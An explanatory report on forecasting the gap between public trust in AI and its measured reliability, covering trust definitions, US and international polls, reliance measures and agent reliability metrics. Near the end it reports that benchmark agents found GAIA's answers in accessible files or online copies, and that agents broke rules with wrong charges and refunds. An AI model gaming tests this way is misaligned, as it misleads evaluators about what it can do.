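# Forecasting the gap between public trust in AI and measured reliability

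## What trust, reliability and the gap between them mean

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the confidence that ordinary people place in systems such as chatbots, self-driving cars and programs that read medical images. Reliability is how consistently those systems get things right. Trust can be higher or lower than reliability, and the difference is called the trust gap. The gap can grow or shrink when people change their minds or when engineers change the systems.

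Suppose a woman photographs a mole on her arm, and an app gives it a score of 8 out of 100 for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A second score shows that her photo looks little like the ones the software learned from. She can rely on the first score or check with a doctor. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), reports a study in which 418 people in the UK viewed similar screens. Each person saw fifteen skin lesions and, after each one, rated how much they trusted the result and how accurate they thought it was.

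The woman's stated trust is how far she would say she trusts the app if a pollster asked. Her reliance is what she does with the app's answer. If she skips the doctor, she relies on the app without checking it. The app's capability is what it can do at its best or on average, usually measured as a success rate on some test. Its reliability is how dependably it gives correct results on a defined set of tasks, across repeated runs and changed conditions. She cares most about its reliability in use, a narrower measure of how often the app is right about the pictures people actually send it.

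### Trust as an attitude

Much of the research on trust in machines starts from a definition in *Trust in automation* (2004), by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust, whether in a person or a machine, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. If the woman already had a biopsy result, she would not need to trust the app, and if she had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, the question of trust would hardly come up.

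In organisational research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and some writers equate it with the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because a researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" will attribute to trust what actually resulted from a heavy workload or an operator's doubts about their own skill.

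### Trust in what?

The woman might think that the app reads moles very well, that the company behind it will sell her photographs, and that AI in medicine will leave society worse off. She can hold all three views without contradiction, and any of them might affect her answer to a pollster who asks whether she trusts AI.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by psychologists (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), makes a simpler distinction between performance trust and moral trust, and gives good reasons to think that the two can differ. Autonomous weapons with better sensors could outperform soldiers, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. In one study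 of twenty AI systems, performance was a stronger indicator of overall trust than morality for Google Maps, while the reverse was true for killer drones.

Only trust in a system's competence can be compared directly with its reliability, because both can be expressed as success rates. If someone expects an app to be right nine times in ten, we can calculate the difference between that rate and the one measured in a test. Trust in a company concerns whether people will keep their word and look after their customers, so it could be compared with a record of broken promises, but not with an error rate. The belief that AI benefits society is broader still, since it covers jobs, power and much else, and no test set can establish whether it is true.

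Questionnaires often mix judgments of reliability with judgments of integrity. Everett and colleagues note that a widely used scale of trust in automation combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. A privacy scandal could lower that score without changing anyone's estimate of how often the system is right, and an analyst would then report a fall in overtrust that never happened. Good test results are also unlikely to win over people who object to a system's owners. *Before and beyond trust* (2021), a paper on medical AI, cites care.data, a scheme for sharing English patients' records, as a case where asking a doubtful public for trust was counterproductive.

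### Saying and doing

What people say about their trust in an AI system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, and can overstate or understate that reliance. Everett and colleagues cite many studies in which people say they trust an AI system but then don't use it. They also cite newer work showing the reverse, including a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements by similar amounts in response to both. Lee and See report a similar, older finding that people said they preferred automated aids to human helpers but then neglected the automated aids more.

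How much people rely on AI doesn't depend only on how much they trust it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people lean on a tool to save time or effort, whatever they think of its accuracy. Someone may also distrust a system and still have to use it, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives as a reason to measure reliance separately. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on health questions put to chatbots, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they trust it. So a forecast that stated trust will fall by some amount is, on its own, little help in predicting whether people will check more answers.

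### Capability and reliability

The skin-lesion study also illustrates the difference between what a system can do and how dependably it does it. The classifier behind the scores was capable on images held back from its training, where it would rank a melanoma as more suspicious than a harmless mole about 95% of the time. But Ventura and colleagues also showed some of their participants that small distortions of a photograph, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it, could change the output a great deal even though the lesion was the same. Someone taking a photo with a phone in a dim bathroom can easily introduce such distortions. Ventura and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that skin-cancer classifiers can match or beat non-expert clinicians on curated test images, but that their performance varies substantially from one dataset or setting to the next.

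A person can therefore be right about a system's capability and still expect too much of it. Someone who reads "95%" in a headline might reasonably expect that accuracy on her own blurry picture, but the figure doesn't measure how well the system handles pictures like hers.

### The gap and its sign

The trust gap is the success rate people expect minus the success rate measured on the same tasks. If users expect the mole app to be right 90% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, the gap is +10 percentage points, and a positive gap is overtrust. If they expect 70%, the gap is −10 points, which is undertrust. It matters that both rates are for the same tasks, as the headline example shows.

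The idea comes from Lee and See, who plot trust on the vertical axis against a system's capability on the horizontal. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, which they call calibrated trust. Overtrust lies above the line, and what they call distrust lies below it. (Forecasters use "calibration" for a related property of stated confidence, where answers given with 80% confidence should turn out right 80% of the time.) Lee and See add two refinements that an average hides. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a superb system and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. For example, the public might expect a chatbot to score 80% on every subject when it scores 95% on some and 65% on others. The average gap could then be zero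 even though the public is wrong about every subject.

Both kinds of error can be harmful. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) write that overtrust exposes people to preventable harm, while undertrust forgoes the benefits of systems that work, which in medicine can itself do harm. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms from excessive reliance that range from false legal accusations to death. As an example of undertrust, Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Undertrust seldom makes the news because missed benefits don't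 cause a visible accident. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, so the harm from a ten-point gap varies. For the woman with the mole, wrongly believing a "benign" result could be fatal, while wrongly doubting it would mean an unnecessary appointment.

Overtrust and undertrust are errors of expectation. The researchers Parasuraman and Riley gave the matching errors of behaviour their usual names in 1997. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or biases their decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that could help. They also describe abuse, where designers and managers automate a job without considering how this affects the people left running it. Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but trust doesn't fully determine behaviour. For example, a nurse with forty patients may accept a machine's advice even though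 she doubts it.

Parasuraman and Riley write that the common cause of disuse is false alarms, which become frequent when designers ignore how rare the thing they are trying to detect is. If a detector is right 95% of the time, both when a fault is present and when it is absent, and the fault occurs once in a thousand checks, then a thousand checks will produce about one true alarm and fifty false ones. An operator who expects every alarm to be false will nearly always be right. Whether this operator undertrusts the detector depends on whether one compares that expectation with the detector's overall accuracy or with the share of its alarms that are true.

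### The objection that machines cannot be trusted at all

Many philosophers regard "trust in AI" as a confusion. The argument goes back to Annette Baier, who observed in 1986 that trust can end in betrayal, whereas plain reliance, such as relying on an alarm clock, can end only in disappointment. According to *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra ingredient, but they disagree about whether that ingredient is goodwill, a moral commitment or something else.

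In *In AI We Trust*, the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020) applies this to AI. He lists what it takes for A to trust B to do something: A has confidence in B, believes B is competent, is vulnerable to what B does, could feel betrayed by B, and credits B with the right sort of motive. He argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because software feels nothing towards its users and cannot bear responsibility. He concludes that we can rely on AI but not trust it. He also worries that calling software trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. In his example, a buyer on eBay relies on the site's algorithms and trusts the company. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) reaches a similar position by a different argument, treating trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates, including those with developers, deployers and lawmakers.

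There are decent replies. People often say that they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and *Trustworthy AI* (2024) argues that anyone whose theory implies they are all mistaken must explain the mistake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, arguing that one kind of trust consists in no longer asking whether a thing will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, and may well feel betrayed if it doesn't.

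Ryan seems right that blaming an app makes little sense, and his critics seem right about how people talk, but their dispute hardly matters for the trust gap. The gap requires only an expected success rate and something at stake, and Ryan accepts that the confidence, competence and vulnerability these involve can apply to AI. Renaming it an expectation gap would not change any of the numbers. The objection does make survey answers harder to interpret, because if people can trust only other people, someone who says she trusts an AI system may be talking about its makers. Everett and colleagues cite some evidence against this, a study whose participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" unnatural, but that shows only that the words sound right to them. Nguyen's account is also useful here because it points to whether people check, which an observer can count.

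### What a forecast has to name

Defining a gap also requires tasks with answers that someone can score. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the fog with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's claim about distance was well placed but didn't help her, because distance was the wrong basis for choosing a path. Benk and Sokol argue that comparing trust with trustworthiness presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. The gap is undefined for such requests, even with a better survey.

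Where answers can be scored, a forecast still has to specify whose trust, on what task, by what measure and when. The political scientist Russell Hardin's formula for trust, "A trusts B to do X", covers much of this. A is a population, and the choice of population matters because average trust in AI differs widely between countries. B is a system and X is a task; Everett and colleagues say that "Do people trust AI?" should be replaced by "Trust which AI to do what?" The measure determines whether the forecast is about stated trust, reliance or an expected success rate. Ventura and colleagues found that their participants could hardly separate trust in a result from an estimate of its accuracy, which suggests that one might be converted into the other, though the finding comes from a single narrow task. The date matters because an app can keep its name while the model inside it changes, so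 an opinion formed on last year's version may be wrong about this year's.

A testable forecast specifies the people, the AI system, the task, the date and the size of the gap. For example, one could forecast that in December 2028, UK adults will expect phone apps that classify moles to be right at least ten percentage points more often than those apps are on photographs that users take themselves. This may well be false, and a survey and a test of the apps could show that. No evidence could count against the forecast "People will trust AI too much", because it leaves out all of these details.

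## Measuring public trust in AI

Calculating a trust gap requires knowing how often people expect a system to be right, which large opinion polls on AI seldom measure. Instead, pollsters ask how much people trust AI, or how much of the time they think they can trust it, and report the share who chose one of the more trusting answers. In American polls from November 2025 to May 2026, that share ranged from about 20% to 50%. Most of the difference comes from how pollsters worded the question and which answers they counted as trust, rather than from changes in opinion over those six months.

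### Trust in AI's information

Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 American adults on 19–23 March 2026 and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust "the information generated by AI". According to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 3% answered "almost all of the time", 18% "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The top two answers total 21%, compared with 22% in April 2025 (trend tables, Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a difference well within the poll's margin of error. Over the same year, however, the share who had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%.

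NORC, a survey research organisation in Chicago, put a similar question to 1,090 adults on 7–9 November 2025: "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that 5% had a lot of trust, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none at all. NORC asked about AI use in April, August and November, but about trust only in November, so its data can't show a trend in trust.

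On a quick reading, NORC's poll suggests that half of Americans trust AI's information, and Quinnipiac's, four months later, suggests that a fifth do. Other polls fall in between. In late March and early April 2026, the online pollster YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to "provide accurate information". In February, in a poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) had asked about trust in AI without naming a task. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May poll in which the polling company Morning Consult also named no task, asking 1,048 adults, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?"

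| Pollster | Dates | What people rated | Answers that count as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | Information from AI | Almost all or most of the time | 21% |
| YouGov | 13–16 February 2026 | AI, no task named | A great deal or a fair amount | 35% |
| Laughlin, Morning Consult | 6 May 2026 | AI, no task named | A lot or some | 37% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | AI's ability to provide accurate information | A great deal or a fair amount | 47% |
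| NORC | 7–9 November 2025 | Information from AI | A lot or some | 50% |

### Why the figures differ so much

The biggest cause of the difference between the two polls is probably where each pollster draws the line between trust and distrust. Nearly half of respondents chose "only some of the time" in Quinnipiac's poll, and nearly half chose "some trust" in NORC's. NORC counts its middle group as trusting, while Quinnipiac puts its own with those who answered "hardly ever". If Quinnipiac counted "only some of the time" as trust, it would report that 70% of Americans trust AI's information. NORC would report 5% if it counted only those who chose "a lot". The polls agree more than their headlines suggest, since both found very few people with strong trust, a large group in the middle, and roughly a fifth to a quarter who hardly trust AI at all.

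The middle answers are also hard to interpret. "Some trust" sounds like mild approval, while the "only" in "only some of the time" sounds like a complaint. Someone who finds a chatbot dependable on recipes but very poor on case law could honestly choose either. She might expect it to be right 40% of the time or 75%, and a pollster couldn't tell which from her answer.

Measured trust also depends on what people are asked to rate. YouGov's spring poll gives the clearest evidence because the same people rated several tasks at the same time, with the same answer options. In that poll, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones, a spread of 24 points. YouGov's February figure of 35%, from a question that named no task, falls within this range, as one would expect if people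 asked about "AI" blend their views on its accuracy and its ethics.

Survey respondents may have different kinds of AI in mind. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%) and images and videos (7%). Some people gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a type.

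Survey mode, meaning whether people answer by phone, online or in person, also affects the results. Quinnipiac's interviewers read the options aloud, while YouGov's respondents see them on a screen. People tend to favour the last options in a list they hear and the first options in a list they read. Quinnipiac's list ran from "almost all of the time" down to "hardly ever", so interviewing by phone may have lowered its trust figure a little. Online panels can overstate trust because they can miss people who avoid the internet, who are presumably among the least keen on AI. Results also depend on whether a survey offers a "not sure" option. YouGov offered one and 8% took it, whereas Quinnipiac did not read one out and recorded 4% without an answer.

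None of these pollsters randomly assigned people to different wordings or survey modes, so the exact effect of each is unknown. But changing which answers count as trust shifts Quinnipiac's result by 49 points, and changing what people are asked about trusting shifts YouGov's by 24. Interviewing by telephone probably has a smaller effect. Forecasters should therefore compare a question's results only with earlier results from the same question. Putting NORC's 50% and Quinnipiac's 21% on one chart would falsely suggest that trust had collapsed.

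### Competence and approval

Some well-known "trust in AI" questions aren't about accuracy. For example, a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University includes the question "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "a lot" or "some" fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

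Gallup also asked Americans how well AI performs various tasks compared with people, and their ratings improved even though they were coming to like AI less. The share who said AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this shift was toward saying that AI does as well as people, rather than better.

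These comparisons cover different periods, however. Gallup compared its competence ratings with those from 2023, when 40% of respondents said that AI did more harm than good. That share dipped in between but was almost the same in 2026, while perceived competence rose over the three years. Approval has fallen recently, but Gallup's figures don't show whether perceived competence rose within the same year.

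In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while trust in the information AI provides hardly changed. A forecaster who used general approval as a stand-in for expected accuracy would have wrongly predicted a sharp drop in trust.

Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of low trust. That may be true of the 14%, but the 81% could think that two readers catch more problems than one, which is a reasonable view even of a very good tool.

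Morning Consult's daily brand tracking is even less directly about accuracy. Its respondents say whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing", and Laughlin subtracts the share who distrust the brand from the share who trust it to get "net trust". This can make very different reputations look alike. In March and April 2026, Meta AI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had net trust of 8 or 9 points, but 38% of Americans trusted Meta AI and 30% distrusted it, while only 17% trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it, because 73% had no opinion of the company. A scandal that made Anthropic famous might move its score a great deal as people formed their first opinion of it, without changing anyone's mind.

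Average net trust across ten AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, so the direction of the trend depends on the starting month. Pew found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in August 2024, and the same share in February 2026. Pew may have missed a rise and fall between those two polls, since Gallup's and Morning Consult's figures both rose into 2025 and then fell. Meanwhile, the share of people who said they used chatbots reached 49% in April 2026, compared with 31% in May 2024.

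Morning Consult's general question shows the largest recent fall in trust. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share who trust AI "a lot" or "some" dropped from 44% to 37%, and the share who don't trust it at all rose from 27% to 36%. Together with Quinnipiac's flat result, this suggests that Americans were losing trust in AI as a whole more than in its answers, though the two polls cover different months.

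### Trust in other countries

The broadest international survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries answered online how willing they were to trust AI, on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues randomly assigned each person to consider AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were ambivalent.

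A larger share of the same people, 58%, agreed that AI was trustworthy. The report's explanation is that trusting a system means accepting a risk, while calling it trustworthy does not. The 58% is an average of 65% for technical ability, which includes accurate and reliable output, and 52% for safe and ethical use. The 65% is probably the closest of all these numbers to what is needed to measure the trust gap, although it is still the share of people who agree, not the success rate they expect.

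The Melbourne researchers had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the later survey, the share of people in those countries who saw AI systems as trustworthy had fallen from 63% to 56%. The share willing to rely on AI output fell from 52% to 43%, with Japan dropping from 43% to 21%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. The report suggests that people who use AI more have learned more about its limits, including that it can make things up. That's plausible, but the researchers drew a fresh sample each time, so they can't show that the people who took up AI are the ones who lost trust in it. People also likely had different systems in mind when asked about "AI" once chatbots were everywhere, in which case part of the fall reflects a change in what they were rating.

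Another long-running survey, by the polling company Ipsos, found a different trend in perceived benefits. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements about AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects the results. Across the countries surveyed, the share who agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. In the Melbourne survey, the share who thought the benefits of AI outweigh its risks fell from 50% to 41% between 2022 and 2024. The two surveys cover different sets of countries, but the wording probably matters too. "Risks" is more alarming than "drawbacks", and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, whereas the Melbourne researchers let people call the benefits and risks balanced. Both surveys found that anxiety has grown. In the Ipsos survey, the share who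 said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025. A forecaster can put more weight on the rise in worry than on either trend in perceived benefits.

Trust in AI differs far more between countries than it changes over time. In the Melbourne survey, willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Morning Consult found a similar pattern for ChatGPT in April 2026, with net trust of 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Sampling may explain some of the difference. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the Melbourne survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall, and so may use AI more. People in some countries also choose the positive end of almost any scale more readily than people in others. These problems affect comparisons between countries more than comparisons of the same country from one year to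 the next.

On that second kind of comparison, American opinion looks unusual. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT's net trust rose in 12 of 15 countries between April 2025 and April 2026, by as much as 11 points in Indonesia. It fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. Forecasts built on American polls, which are the most plentiful, could easily get the direction wrong elsewhere.

### Measuring reliance

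All the measures so far, including the Melbourne question about willingness to rely on AI, record stated trust, because they use people's descriptions of themselves. Measuring reliance requires observing what people do with an AI's answer.

One possible measure of trust in AI is how often people open the sources it cites. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults to see how they responded to the AI-written summaries that Google puts above some search results. TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* reports that 18% of the 68,879 searches in the data produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

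People say they click more often than Pew observed. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults for a marketing agency, in which 13.3% said they click through to a website every time they see a summary, 30.5% said often and 41.5% said sometimes. Pew's figures are compatible with 41.5% clicking sometimes, but not with 13.3% clicking every time. If that many searchers clicked every time, and searched as often as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks in 13% of visits, well above the 8% that Pew observed. Both samples are small and they differ, but the most likely explanation is that people overstate how much they check.

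Clicks are still an imperfect measure of checking. Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may favour simple questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, that would have led to few clicks anyway. People can also check an answer against what they already know without clicking, or click a link because they want to buy something. In an experiment, researchers can control the questions and count how often people look up the source or redo the work themselves. Even then, people may skip checking because they are in a hurry rather than because they trust the answer.

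A more direct approach is to see whether people let the system change their minds. They answer a question alone, see the system's answer, and then answer again. For questions with a few fixed options, researchers count how often people switch to the system's answer when it differs from their own. For numerical estimates, they calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate)

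Suppose a man guesses that a flat would sell for £200,000, an AI tool estimates £300,000, and he revises his guess to £250,000. He has moved halfway to the tool's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if he had ignored the tool and 1 if he had adopted its estimate. The measure can detect influence that people would deny in a survey, as in the study of AI moral advisers mentioned earlier.

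At work, the natural equivalent is the override rate, which is how often staff overrule the system. A hospital, for example, can count how many computer alerts its doctors dismiss. But the override rate doesn't measure whether staff were right to overrule the system. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users overrule it 10% of the time, they may be catching every mistake or rejecting only good answers. To tell which, someone has to record the correct answer in each case, and few workplaces do this routinely.

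### Why people use what they say they don't trust

Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls the difference between use and trust in the university's poll a striking contradiction. Even if all 21% of adults who trust AI's information most of the time also use AI for research, another 30% of adults must use it for research while they trust it only some of the time or less, or have no opinion. In the international survey, the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* found that 66% of people used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

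People can report low trust in AI's information and still use AI, because polls ask about that information in general, while people choose what to use AI for. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would be unfit to give advice about medication, but it could still be good at suggesting names for a boat or finding a half-remembered film, whose title is quick to check. People who never use AI also account for part of the difference, because they lower the average for trust. In Pew's survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, and NORC found much higher trust among daily users.

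People don't always choose to use AI. Search engines show AI summaries whether or not the searcher wants them, and 60% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they read them. When Pew separately asked people who had seen such summaries, 53% said they had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot.

AI use is also hard to measure. Pew found that 49% of adults "ever use" a chatbot, so about half don't, whereas only 26% told YouGov in the spring that they never use AI tools. YouGov's February poll found that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot use as up substantially since 2024, when Pew's figure was 33%, but notes that Pew has since changed the question, which previously asked whether people had ever used one. None of these questions measures reliance, since someone can ask a chatbot for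 advice and then ignore it.

People may also use AI they distrust because they trust themselves to catch its mistakes. When Morning Consult asked Americans who can use AI responsibly, net trust was 16 points for themselves and −14 for AI companies. In the Melbourne survey, 55% said they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses. But if people with this confidence open sources as rarely as the searchers in Pew's data, their distrust does little to protect them from plausible wrong answers.

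## Measuring how reliable AI systems are

Measuring the trust gap also requires measuring how often a system is right. Developers usually report this as one success rate, from a single run through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. But two AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking flights or editing files) could each complete 60% of an office's filing jobs and fail in different ways. Agent A might always succeed with spreadsheets and always fail with scanned letters, so the staff would soon learn to file the letters themselves. Agent B might succeed 60% of the time with every kind of document, so nobody could predict which jobs it would fail. The failures might also differ in severity, if one agent misnamed folders and the other deleted them. Most offices would much rather have the agent whose failures they can anticipate and repair, even though both have the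 same success rate.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have long had to worry about rare failures.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under identical conditions. It also covers whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of money and computing power.

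Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change. The researchers reword the request, change the data format or make a tool fail, then divide the new success rate by the original one. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% on reworded requests scores 0.75.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration here means that the agent's own confidence, rather than its users' trust, matches its success rate. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. For example, a code-review agent that reports 70% confidence in every review would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of its reviews were correct, but its confidence wouldn't help users choose which reviews to check.

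Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often an agent breaks rules such as "verify the caller's identity", and how much harm results when it does. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but report safety separately. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average.

### Repeating the same task

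To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and work out p, the share of runs that succeed. Then they calculate

outcome consistency = the mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

If an agent succeeds on half its runs, p is 0.5 and the task scores 0, the lowest possible. If it succeeds on every run, p is 1 and the score is 1. If it succeeds on four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is only 0.6², or 0.36.

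An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers run, the agent with the lowest success rate (17%) has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of fifteen, at 0.80. Consistency describes the pattern of an agent's failures, so it can't replace the success rate when measuring the trust gap.

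The number of runs also affects the score. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time will score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its runs will often split four to one or even five to nil by chance. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so the consistency scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, an early summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, are too low. Scores on the corrected leaderboard, which also includes newer models, range from 55% to 87%.

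Two other measures also use repeated runs, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Researchers then average the results over all tasks. For the two filing agents, five attempts at each job would give these results:

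| | Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always files spreadsheets, never letters) | 60% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B (60% chance on every job) | 60% | 0.04 | 99% | 8% |

The right measure depends on whether someone can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can let agent B try five times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. An airline that lets an agent decide refund requests can't do this. If five customers in identical circumstances ask for refunds, the airline wants all five to get the right answer, and agent B would manage that only 8% of the time. Pass@k measures capability, while pass^k is much closer to what most people mean by reliability. Princeton researchers found a substantial difference between the two for every model they tested.

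### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers as an airline's customer service assistant. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because others had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

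They ran every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. They also had a language model write five rewordings of each task, made 20% of tool calls fail, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. Another language model checked the transcripts for rules the agents had broken.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency and discrimination improved little, and on GAIA some of the newest models discriminated worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has a success rate of 80% but a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Its stated confidence would therefore give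 a user almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

Surprisingly, most agents handled tool failures well, but many had trouble when someone merely reworded the request. Larger models were also often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from their scales. Success rates on the leaderboard range from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that always fails can still score well on consistency, and on robustness because it does no worse when conditions change, so reliability scores start high and have less room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much closer each measure gets to a perfect score. Between the least and the most accurate agents, the failure rate falls by about three-quarters (from 83% to 20%), and the shortfall in reliability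 falls by about half (from 0.31 to 0.15). Reliability still lags, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and more accurate agents tend to be more reliable.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and each agent used only one set of supporting software. The language model that judged safety makes mistakes. Other researchers might reasonably pick different metrics or weight them differently. Switching off randomness may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy.

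Faulty tests are another problem. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent that confidently gives the right answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers, either in a file they could access or on websites that host copies of the test. They closed these loopholes for the final version.

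The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable public models in late 2026, so it is unclear whether the lag has continued into this generation.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

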